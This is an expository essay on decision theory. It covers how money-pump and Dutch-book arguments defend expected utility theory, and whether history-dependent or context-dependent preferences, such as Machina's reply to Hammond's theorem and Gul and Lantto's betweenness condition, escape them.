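# History-dependent and context-dependent preferences and the exploitation arguments for coherence

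## How money pumps and Dutch books work

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that has preferences and makes choices, ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow. Its standard account is expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest total. Real people break this rule fairly often, and some see nothing wrong with that even after a theorist has pointed it out. Money-pump arguments, which concern preferences, and Dutch book arguments, which concern degrees of belief, are meant to show them what is wrong. Both kinds of argument describe a series of trades or bets that someone who breaks the rule would accept one at a time, but that together would leave them worse off for certain.

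The obvious reply is that the agent could remember what it has paid and turned down, and take that into account when the next offer comes. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether preferences may rationally depend on the past, the other options available, the wording of an offer, or how an outcome came about. But if preferences may depend on anything at all, it is hard to see what behaviour could still violate expected utility theory.

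### Outcomes, prospects and the four axioms

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend every part of expected utility theory by arguments of this kind, and begins with some definitions. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a lottery ticket, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome. Preferences hold between prospects. Expected utility theory is then the claim that there is some function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent likes prospect X at least as well as prospect Y exactly when

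Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in X.

Nobody has to carry such a function around in their head. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, a theorem guarantees that one exists whenever the agent's preferences obey four axioms, and the axioms mention only preferences:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent likes at least one at least as well as the other. Sartre's example of a man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country is a violation, if he can neither rank the two nor call them level.
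- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, then it likes X at least as well as Z.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which of them the agent prefers. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris should prefer a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between Paris and home.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not run any risk of death for the second bar, however tiny, violates this.

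Gustafsson offers money pumps against violations of the first three. Violations of Continuity allow only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds.

Most of the literature starts from a more obvious violation, the preference cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles can arise in ordinary ways. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and so always prefers the cup with one lump less, but can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives a more striking case. Someone compares a hundred options in a hundred different respects, and prefers whichever of two options wins in the overwhelming majority of them. The rankings can be arranged so that the second option beats the first in ninety-nine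 respects, the third beats the second in ninety-nine, and so on up to the hundredth, which loses to the first in ninety-nine. Each preference looks well supported, but together they form a cycle.

### Three trades, and how foresight stops them

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In it, an academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step in rank is worth more than $500, but prefers C to A because of the extra $1,000. In Gustafsson's version, the dean knows these preferences and offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, then B in exchange for C and another $20, then A in exchange for B and another $20. The academic accepts each offer and ends up with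 the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same trades.

A money pump needs only one fee. A⁻ denotes A minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. The agent swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A⁻, so it ends up with what it started with, minus the fee.

This version of the story proves little, because the academic does not know what the dean will offer next, and anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. The loss counts against the academic's preferences only if the academic knows the whole series of offers from the start. Philosophers therefore now use a stricter definition, in which a money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, where an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

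However, an agent that knows the whole series of offers can stop it by reasoning backward from the last one, a method called backward induction. The offers form a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a node at each point where the agent has to choose. At node 3, the agent would be holding B and would trade it for A⁻. Accepting B at node 2 therefore means ending up with A⁻, while refusing means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A, and presumably to A⁻ too, so it would refuse B. This means that at node 1 it is choosing between C and A. It takes C and makes no more trades. It has paid no fee and has a contract it prefers to the one it started with.

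Many philosophers once thought this defeated the argument. Rabinowicz had argued for the same view in 1995, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that foresight does not stop. It uses a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses, for three rounds. Refusing no longer ends the series and only leaves the agent one step further back on the circle at the end. Since the agent always prefers the next step, it trades in every round and pays.

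To reason backward, the agent in this pump must predict that it would choose sensibly even at nodes it could reach only by choosing foolishly, and an agent that had just chosen foolishly might reasonably doubt that. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids this problem with a pump that needs no backward reasoning. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. The ice-cream man offers her strawberry for vanilla at a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer is better by her own preferences, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. The pump works only if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she owns and her choices don't influence one another, and it can't be used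 against an academic who can hold only one job.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a simpler repair. The agent again starts with A and has the same cyclic preferences. It receives up to three offers, but this time accepting any of them ends the series.

| Node | Offer | What the agent expects to end up with if it refuses | What it takes |
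|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ for A | B | A⁻ |
| 2 | B for A | C | B |
| 3 | C for A | A | C |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At node 3, the agent would choose C over A. At node 2, it knows that refusing B means getting C, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B. At node 1, it therefore knows that refusing the offer means ending up with B. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays immediately, even though it gets nothing for its money and could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

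Doubts about the agent's trust in itself do not undermine the argument here, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting itself, at nodes it can reach by rational choices. Suppose that refusing at node 1 were rational. Then the agent would still trust itself at node 2. Suppose that refusing there were also rational. Then the agent would expect to take C at node 3, so refusing B would mean getting C, which it likes less. Refusing at node 2 is therefore not rational, and the agent would take B. But then refusing at node 1 would mean getting B rather than A⁻, and the agent prefers A⁻, so refusing at node 1 is not rational either.

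The agent can lose a large sum this way. Suppose it always prefers the better of two neighbouring options in the cycle, even when that option costs a cent more. Then the exploiter can lengthen the series until the last offer is C for one cent and the first is A for $1,000,000.02. By the same backward reasoning, now applied to about a hundred million offers, the agent pays the million dollars at the first node.

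### What the argument assumes

In Gustafsson's accounting, the argument from this pump to the irrationality of cycles has six premises:

1. The agent reasons backward, at least at nodes which it can reach without an irrational choice.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
3. An agent that prefers X to Y would pay some fee, perhaps a tiny one, to have X rather than Y. Otherwise it could escape by never preferring to pay for anything.
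4. The decision tree is possible. This is less trivial than it looks, since an outcome whose description mentions what else was on offer will not fit into every tree.
5. If certain preferences force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in all situations. How seldom one meets such a dean is beside the point.
6. What is rational at a point in a tree depends only on what can still be reached from it.

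The last of these is decision-tree separability, which many economists call "consequentialism". The argument uses it at node 3, where the agent has already turned down A⁻ and B and can no longer get either. Separability means that these refusals have no bearing on the remaining choice, which is simply between C and A. The agent prefers C, so it takes C, and everything above that row in the table follows.

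The argument requires separability. Without it, an agent that considers the whole tree could decide at the outset to refuse every trade, carry out that plan, and end up with A. But it would then have to keep A at node 3, where it prefers C. Refusing at the earlier nodes doesn't avoid this problem, because if the agent would take C at node 3, those refusals are mistakes, and it can work that out in advance. Anyone who recommends refusing every trade therefore has to say whether the agent acts against its preference at node 3 or whether what came before has changed that preference. Gustafsson argues that neither is rational.

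### Four kinds of chooser

How an agent fares in a money pump depends as much on its way of choosing as on its preferences. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A naive chooser picks an acceptable plan from all those available and takes the first step without asking whether it will stick to the plan, then repeats this at the next node. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by reasoning backward from the end of the decision tree, and chooses now accordingly. A resolute chooser follows the plan it has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without a plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known advocate of resolute choice.

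Suppose all four have the same cyclic preferences, and each would find A, B or C acceptable, but not A⁻, when choosing once from all the options. They end up as follows.

| Chooser | Simple three-trade pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A⁻ | C |
| Naive | A, C or A⁻ | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A⁻ |
| Resolute | A, B or C, as planned | A, B or C, as planned |

The myopic chooser loses money in the simple pump but is not harmed by the Upfront Money Pump. In the Upfront pump, it turns down A⁻ because it prefers A, turns down B for the same reason, and leaves with C. The sophisticated chooser avoids the simple pump but loses money in the Upfront one, which works only on an agent that looks ahead and expects to ignore the past when it gets to node 3. Myopia is not a general defence, since a different series of offers will exploit the myopic chooser. But no single pump is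 enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument also needs the premise that the rational way to choose is to look ahead and ignore the past.

Only the resolute chooser is safe in both columns, and its safety depends on the supposition about acceptable options. Rabinowicz points out that in some cycles no option in the full set may be worth choosing, since the agent prefers another option to each one. A resolute agent with such a cycle has no plan to adopt and follow.

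### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives one of the simplest examples. An agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. If degrees of belief fix the prices that the agent finds fair, it will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1. If both degrees of belief were 0.49, the bookmaker would buy the bets instead, and the agent would collect 98 cents and owe $1.

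The two numbers in the example break the laws of probability because they do not add up to one. *Dutch Book Arguments*, the main entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and gives the general result that if an agent's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the laws, no such set exists, given suitable limits on the bets. The argument needs the converse because the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the laws if obeying them might not remove it.

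When the bets in a Dutch book are all offered at once, the agent can easily avoid it by adding up the prices and declining the package, even if it considers each bet fair on its own. A Dutch book offered in stages is harder to avoid, because the agent's view of what is fair may have changed by the time of the last bet. It then raises the same issue as a money pump, which is whether the agent may take past offers into account when deciding on the current one.

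### What a preference can depend on

Suppose the agent at node 3, which holds A and could have C, prefers C to A in an ordinary choice but prefers A to C after refusing A⁻ and B. This preference is history-dependent, meaning that the agent's preference between the remaining options varies with past events, past choices or options no longer available. Reasoning backward, the agent expects to keep A at node 3. Refusing at node 2 therefore leads to A, which it prefers to B, and refusing at node 1 also leads to A, which it prefers to A⁻. It therefore refuses both offers and escapes the pump without acting against its preferences. We can say that the agent has violated separability, or we can write the refusals into the outcomes, so that "A after turning down two offers" is a different outcome from plain A, and say that it has respected separability in a different tree. Much of the later argument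 depends on which description is better.

Menu-dependent preferences vary with what else is on offer, not with what happened in the past. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when his only options are mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

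Other preferences depend on how the options are described. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuse it when told that 10 in 100 die. This dependence is the hardest of the four to defend, because the options themselves have not changed.

An agent may also care about process. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she was indifferent before. Her preference also formally depends on history, but her reason is that the toss was fair, and people ordinarily care about fairness. An agent that keeps A because it once refused B has no such obvious explanation.

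The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a scheme by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that helps separate these cases. They distinguish properties of an option itself, such as the weight of a slice of cake; properties it has in relation to a context, such as being the largest slice on the plate; and properties of the context alone, such as the host's presence in the room. Being chosen after the agent refused something better is a property of the second kind. The scheme doesn't specify which properties an agent may reasonably care about, and without some limit on them, almost any pattern of choice can count as consistent.

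### Exploitable and irrational

Rabinowicz divides the traditional view of money pumps into two claims, that somebody can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences and that this shows the preferences to be irrational. He accepts the first claim because of his persistent exploiter example, but doubts the second.

His doubt comes from a Dutch book carried out in stages. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tomorrow into giving a certain hypothesis a probability of only 1/2. On her evidence today, the right probability if this happens is 3/4. Today a bookmaker sells her, for 1, a bet that pays 5 if the brainwashing takes place. For 15 he sells her a bet that pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing. She considers both prices fair today. If she is brainwashed, he will offer tomorrow to buy the second bet back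 for 10, which she will then consider fair. Without the brainwashing she loses 1. With it she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, so she again loses 1 overall. She can foresee all this. But if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, and makes each bet slightly more favorable to her, backward reasoning leads her to accept everything. Yet her beliefs today are not at fault, since her evidence supports them.

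This is a good case, but Rabinowicz concedes that it does not transfer neatly to cycles. The woman expects her judgement to get worse, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences expects to keep the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson makes a related point in reply to philosophers who compare a single agent over time to a group. People with different aims may each act sensibly and still end up worse off together. But the successive stages of an agent with cyclic preferences all want the same things, so one would expect them to do better.

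An agent can also have incoherent beliefs without losing money. It may never meet a bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. It may even profit, because reversing the bets that guarantee it a loss produces bets that guarantee it a gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". None of this shows that its beliefs are sound. For the same reason, Gustafsson does not predict that agents with cyclic preferences will lose money, and treats the possible loss only as a sign of a fault in the preferences.

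Some ways of avoiding the loss concede that the cyclic preferences are at fault. An academic who sees the dean coming and stops preferring C to A will keep the $60 but no longer has the cycle, and Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument. An agent also keeps its money if it retains the cycle in everyday choices and departs from it only at node 3, because of what it has turned down on the way. This agent has not yet conceded any fault, but it still has to explain why an offer that is permanently gone should matter to it.

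## Preferences that depend on risks already run

An agent can lose an option by turning it down or by chance. It seems less odd for the loss to affect the agent's later choices when it happened by chance. Whether a rational agent may let it do so determines whether rationality requires Independence, the axiom that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one is preferred. The main argument for Independence assumes that a risk stops mattering once it has come to nothing.

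### The Allais gambles

The standard case against Independence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. An agent holds one of a hundred numbered lottery tickets, without knowing which, and chooses what tickets 90 to 100 pay. The safe option pays $1M on all eleven. The risky option pays $5M on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Whichever option the agent chooses, tickets 1 to 89 pay $1M each in the rich lottery and nothing in the poor lottery.

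In the rich lottery, the safe option amounts to $1M for certain, and the risky option amounts to an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. In the poor lottery, the safe option is an 11% chance of $1M and the risky option is a 10% chance of $5M. Lotito reports in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that people most often choose the safe option in the rich lottery and the risky option in the poor one.

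Nobody who maximises expected utility can choose that way. Preferring the safe option in the rich lottery means that

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0).

Subtracting 0.89·u($1M) from both sides and adding 0.89·u($0) gives

0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0),

which is a preference for the safe option in the poor lottery. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the agent picks, so their prize drops out of the comparison.

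Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made the usual choices himself and then decided he had been wrong. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) recounts Savage's comparison to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio for another $93.85, since the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

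Other theorists see no mistake in the Allais choices and have built theories to fit them. One is rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. Here the agent considers, for each prize, its chance of doing at least that well, and passes that chance through a weighting function r. Take an agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M. It values a prospect at

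V = (chance of at least $1M)² + (chance of $5M)².

Squaring leaves a probability of 1 unchanged and reduces every probability between 0 and 1, so this agent gives extra weight to certainty. In the rich lottery it values the safe option at 1 and the risky one at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the poor lottery it values the safe option at 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one at 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. It therefore makes the Allais choices, taking the safe option in the rich lottery and the risky one in the poor lottery.

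### Three principles that force Independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond published a theorem that appears to show that such an agent is irrational. In its now usual form, the theorem is that three principles together imply Independence. The first is decision-tree separability, which the money pumps already needed. The second is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out, at each later point, the plan it judged best at the start. The third is reduction, which requires an agent to value a plan exactly as it values the one-off prospect the plan amounts to.

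Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, show that the core of the proof needs only a very small tree. The tree opens with a chance event that, with probability p > 0, leads the agent to a choice between prospects X and Y. Otherwise the agent receives prospect Z and the tree ends. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y when those are its only options.

1. At the node, only X and Y remain. By separability the agent chooses as it would if the tree had started there, so it takes X and would not accept Y.
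2. Before the chance event the agent can plan to take X at the node or plan to take Y. If it liked the Y plan at least as well, dynamic consistency would make Y an acceptable choice at the node, and Y is not acceptable there. So the agent prefers the X plan.
3. By reduction, it values the X plan as it values the prospect pX + (1 − p)Z, and the Y plan as it values pY + (1 − p)Z. So it prefers the first mixture to the second.

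By the same steps, an agent that is indifferent between X and Y must be indifferent between the two mixtures. Since X, Y, Z and p were arbitrary, the agent satisfies Independence. If its preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, it maximises expected utility.

The words "could have been anything" matter because Hammond's theorem covers every finite tree that one can build from the available outcomes. An agent that only faced certain trees might follow all three principles without satisfying Independence.

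Hammond's 2022 restatement of dynamic consistency avoids the demand for willpower that the version above may seem to make. He lets the agent revise its plans at every node and places a condition only on the prospect it ends up with. At each node of each tree, this must be what the agent would choose from all the prospects still within its reach. He derives completeness, transitivity and Independence from this condition, and concludes that the preferences Allais and Machina defended are irrational.

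But a theorem of this form doesn't determine which of its assumptions to keep. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, applies it in the opposite direction, starting from an agent that violates Independence. Such an agent has to give up separability, dynamic consistency or reduction, and it may be able to do without one of them.

### The same choice in two stages

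As Lotito recounts, Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 what happens to someone who makes the Allais choices and keeps separability and reduction. The organiser now draws in two stages, and the agent knows this from the start. First the organiser announces whether the agent's ticket is numbered 1 to 89. If it is, the agent collects the fixed prize. If it isn't, eleven tickets remain, and the agent chooses only then between the safe and risky options.

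The safe option is now $1M for certain, worth 1 to the rank-dependent agent. The risky option is a 10/11 chance of $5M, worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. If the agent ignores tickets 1 to 89, it takes the risky option. In the poor lottery, it had already planned to do so. In the rich lottery, it had planned to take the safe option, because that plan was worth 1 and the risky plan 0.9901. It now abandons its plan even though it foresaw everything that has happened.

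Some version of this exploitation works against anyone who makes the Allais choices and ignores the excluded tickets. After the announcement, the agent is in the same position in both lotteries, but it planned to act differently in each, so whatever it does will break one of its plans.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the risky option in the rich lottery, so its prospect at the start is worth 0.9901 to it. Suppose somebody offers, for a fee, to hold it to the safe option. If its utility is linear in money between $0 and $1M, it will pay any fee below $9,900. Whichever ticket it holds, it ends up with $995,000 after paying $5,000, when it could have had $1M by choosing the safe option after the announcement. That meets the definition of a money pump. Etchart-Vincent also counts such fees as a money pump, including the subscriptions people pay to slimming clubs.

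The agent could get the same result by paying the organiser to keep quiet, because it picks the safe option if it has to choose before hearing anything about its ticket. So it would pay to avoid free information that it could always ignore. Ray Briggs argues more generally, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), that agents of this kind can adopt a strategy even when another available one would leave them better off in every possible state of the world. Katie Steele criticised Hammond's own argument in 2010 and replaced it with a Dutch book carried out in stages, which she thought served his purpose better. The charge against the agent is weaker if it pays no fee, because merely changing its mind leaves it worse off by its first ranking but better off by its second. Johanna Thoma has asked which ranking should be used to measure the loss.

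The agent could avoid exploitation by giving up reduction. It would then work back from the end of the tree, replacing the later choice with a sum of money that it likes equally. The risky option has a utility of about 1.65 after the announcement, so at the start the agent faces an 89% chance of $1M and an 11% chance of something with that utility. It values this at 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which is more than the 1 it assigns to the safe plan. It therefore plans to gamble and does so, without paying anyone. But it values the risky option in the rich lottery at 1.008 when the news comes in two parts and at 0.9901 when it comes all at once, though the prizes and their probabilities are identical. Etchart-Vincent finds this route original and under-explored, and notes that people often violate reduction. She also notes that giving it up complicates every calculation of probabilities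 in a tree.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, kept reduction and dynamic consistency and gave up separability. An agent that violates Independence cares about how the possible outcomes of a prospect combine, so it does not value each branch on its own. Machina objected that separability in a tree is Independence applied over time, so anyone who assumes that the agent will ignore the branches already ruled out and value the rest from scratch is assuming a principle the agent rejects.

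He proposed another way for it to choose. Suppose that the agent had a probability p of reaching its present node, and that h is the prospect it would have had if chance had gone the other way. It should rank each remaining option x by

V(p·x + (1 − p)·h),

with the same V that it used at the start. In the staged lotteries p is 0.11, and h is $1M in the rich lottery and nothing in the poor one.

| Lottery | Value of each plan at the start | Value after the announcement, ignoring tickets 1 to 89 | Value after the announcement, by Machina's rule |
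|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Safe 1, risky 0.9901 | Safe 1, risky 1.65 | Safe 1, risky 0.9901 |
| Poor | Safe 0.0121, risky 0.02 | Safe 1, risky 1.65 | Safe 0.0121, risky 0.02 |

Under this rule, the agent takes the safe option in the rich lottery and the risky option in the poor one, as it planned. It has no reason to pay anyone to hold it to the safe option, since it will take that option anyway. It also does not mind hearing the announcement.

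Machina's agent needs no strength of will to take the safe option, because at that point the agent prefers it. McClennen's resolute chooser would take it while still preferring to gamble. Machina explains, in a passage Gul and Lantto quote, that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant. A pizza I have eaten is gone too, but it affects how much I want another one. Machina used similar examples about eating and watching films, along with the mother who tosses a coin for a treat.

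### A test that every preference passes

The first and last columns of numbers in the table are identical, and would be for any V. Machina's rule gives choosing x at the node the value that the plan to choose x there had at the start, so an agent that follows the rule repeats its original comparison and is dynamically consistent by definition. An agent that preferred $1M to $5M, or that liked a prospect better the more likely it was to pay nothing, would also keep its plans. Gul and Lantto make the same point more formally. If we require only that an agent's behaviour in trees maximise some ranking of prospects, we place no restriction on the ranking.

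I don't think this defeats the reply. Hammond's theorem was supposed to show that violating Independence leads to broken plans or wasted money. Machina describes an agent that violates Independence and avoids both, and one such agent is enough to refute the claim. But he can no longer cite dynamic consistency as evidence that the agent's preferences are sensible.

The reply also assumes that the agent really has these later preferences. Computing V(p·x + (1 − p)·h) does not show whether a person who has just heard that eleven tickets remain would actually prefer the safe million, though experiments with staged gambles bear on this. It is also fair to ask why the person would prefer it. One possible reason is that the holder of ticket 100 would be the only one of a hundred possible ticket holders to go home with nothing in the rich lottery, while ninety out of a hundred do in the poor lottery,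 so the loss might sting more in the rich one. But an outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so the sting belongs in the outcome, and an agent who avoids it at the node has not violated separability. Hammond treats theories of psychological regret in this way. Machina's rule is a real alternative to separability only for an agent that cares about the excluded branch itself and not about any feeling it leaves behind.

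### Where the tree begins

For Hammond, an agent that reaches a node faces a new tree starting there. Machina's agent must start from an earlier point, but the rule does not specify which. The rich lottery may have followed other gambles. The agent might have been born poor or rich, died in infancy, or bought a different house. If every risk since birth counts, p is the tiny probability of ending up in exactly the current situation, and h is a prospect that covers every other life the agent could have led.

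The arithmetic of this case is awkward for Machina. Let X₁ be the chance that option x pays at least $1M and X₅ the chance that it pays $5M, and let H₁ and H₅ be the corresponding chances for h. The rank-dependent agent ranks x by

(p·X₁ + (1 − p)·H₁)² + (p·X₅ + (1 − p)·H₅)².

When this is multiplied out, the terms without X₁ or X₅ are the same for every option. The terms in p² are negligible when p is very small, so long as the other branches had some real chance of paying. What remains is proportional to H₁·X₁ + H₅·X₅, which is an ordinary expected utility, with utilities of 0 for $0, H₁ for $1M and H₁ + H₅ for $5M. So in its everyday choices the agent acts almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser, who cannot make the Allais choices. The preferences that Machina set out to defend remain only where two options have nearly equal expected utility.

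The same is true of functions other than squaring. Epstein's *Behavior under risk* explains Machina's earlier result that any V that varies smoothly with the probabilities is approximately linear in them over small changes. For an agent that takes its whole life into account, almost every choice changes those probabilities only slightly.

If the tree instead begins now, separability and the fee both return. The agent needs a reason to choose a starting point somewhere in between, and Hill (2013) might supply one. He argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that dynamic consistency concerns the contingencies the agent itself envisages and plans for, rather than those a theorist draws. He developed the idea for agents who don't know the probabilities. Hill (2020) goes further and says that the usual clash between dynamic consistency and such agents' preferences rests on a faulty definition.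 On this approach, the tree would begin where the agent began to plan, so the agent could violate only plans it had made.

That seems right, but it doesn't help the rank-dependent agent in the rich lottery, because the organiser explains both stages in advance, as any money pump requires. If Machina's agent adopts this starting point, its choice also depends on when it hears about the lottery. It keeps the safe million if told before the draw, but gambles if told only after the organiser has excluded tickets 1 to 89, even though the same money is at stake and the same eleven tickets are left.

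### What the agent must remember

To apply the rule, the agent has to remember how likely it was to reach the current node and what it would otherwise have had. The latter includes the choices it would have made at nodes it never reached, because those choices help determine h. So it can't settle what to do in one branch before settling what it would do in the others, which rules out ordinary backward reasoning. Etchart-Vincent warns that such an agent may have to compare whole plans one by one, and that there can be a huge number of them. With ten separate nodes and two options at each, an agent that respects separability makes ten comparisons, while this one has 1,024 plans to consider.

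The theory that describes the agent at the start may also fail to describe it later. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) applied Machina's rule to a theory in which degrees of belief need not add up to one, and found that preferences which satisfy the theory's axioms at the start may violate them after the agent has learned something. Someone who first met the agent halfway through the tree would then attribute a different theory to it. The agent was supposed to be equally rational at both times, so this result weakens the claim that the axioms express what is rational as such, although it is not a contradiction.

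### A weaker condition

Gul and Lantto looked for a condition between separability and Machina's complete freedom. They allowed that an agent might be disappointed at having missed something, or elated at having gained something, and asked when neither feeling could have any basis. Suppose that everything the agent can still choose was available at the start, and that one of the remaining options was as good as anything available then. The agent has lost nothing that it should regret and gained nothing new, so Gul and Lantto require that choosing that option still be acceptable.

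The rank-dependent agent violates even this. It values $1M and a ticket with a 70.7% chance of $5M equally, at 1, since 2 × 0.707² is 1. But it values a coin toss between the two at only 0.85. Suppose it can either take $1M outright or toss a coin, where tails gives it the ticket and heads lets it choose again between the ticket and $1M. It is indifferent between taking the money outright and tossing the coin with a plan to choose the ticket on heads. If it tosses and the coin lands heads, by Machina's rule it now values the ticket at 1 and the $1M at 0.85, so it turns down the money, even though at the start it thought nothing better than $1M. It is hard to see what risk it has "consumed" that could explain the refusal.

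Gul and Lantto proved that their condition is equivalent to an axiom called betweenness, given dynamic consistency, continuity and a preference for better chances of better prizes. Betweenness says that an agent which is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Independence implies betweenness, but betweenness does not imply Independence, and it permits the Allais choices. Epstein describes two families of preferences that satisfy it. One of them is weighted utility, in which each prize has a weight w as well as a utility u, and

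V = Σ p·w·u ÷ Σ p·w.

The utilities are still 0, 1 and 2, but now the agent gives $0 a weight of 12 and the other two prizes a weight of 1. In the rich lottery it values the safe option at 1 and the risky one at about 0.982. In the poor lottery it values the safe option at about 0.010 and the risky one at about 0.018. So it again makes the Allais choices, taking the safe option in the rich lottery and the risky one in the poor lottery.

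This agent's choices still depend on history. If it ignored the excluded tickets, it would value the risky option after the announcement at 0.91 and the safe one at 1, and so would break its plan in the poor lottery. But it needs to remember much less than the rank-dependent agent. Gul and Lantto showed that an agent which satisfies betweenness behaves in any one tree like an expected utility maximiser whose utility function depends on that tree. Here the function depends on the tree only through v, the value of the best plan at the start. The agent gives each prize a score of w·(u − v) and picks the option with the highest expected score. In the rich lottery v is 1, and after the announcement the safe option scores 0 and the risky one −0.18. In the poor lottery v is about 0.018, and the safe option scores 0.98 and the risky one 1.78. The agent therefore keeps its plan in both lotteries while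 remembering only v from before the announcement.

Backward reasoning also works again. Gul and Lantto illustrate this with someone deciding how to get to work on Monday. Suppose one of the best plans is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and an equally good plan is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun should be just as good, because what one does in the rain shouldn't depend on what one would have done in the sun. This requirement is also equivalent to betweenness.

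I find this the most defensible form of the reply, although it is narrower than Machina's. It gives up preferences like those of the rank-dependent agent, and it leaves the starting point open, since v is the value of the best plan in whatever tree the agent thinks it is in. Gul and Lantto also exclude the mother who tosses a coin for the treat. She violates even their weak condition, but they attribute the violation to fairness and think it less relevant to a theory of rational choice under risk.

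### How often plans fail

Hammond's argument requires only that a tree in which the agent breaks its plan is possible. A recent result in financial economics shows how much depends on which trees the agent actually faces. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, consider a consumer who saves and invests over many periods. Economists would like such a consumer's preferences to have three properties: the consumer keeps to their plans, their attitude to risk is independent of their willingness to shift spending between years, and they don't care when they learn how a risk has turned out, provided their consumption stays the same. The third property is close to what reduction requires. No standard model has all three properties in every tree.

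Expected utility ties a consumer's attitude to risk to its attitude to variation in consumption over time. Under the most popular alternative, the two are separate and the consumer still follows its earlier plans, but it cares about when news arrives. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation that, under parameter settings common in finance, such a consumer would give up about 30% of its lifetime consumption to learn everything early, even though it could not use the information.

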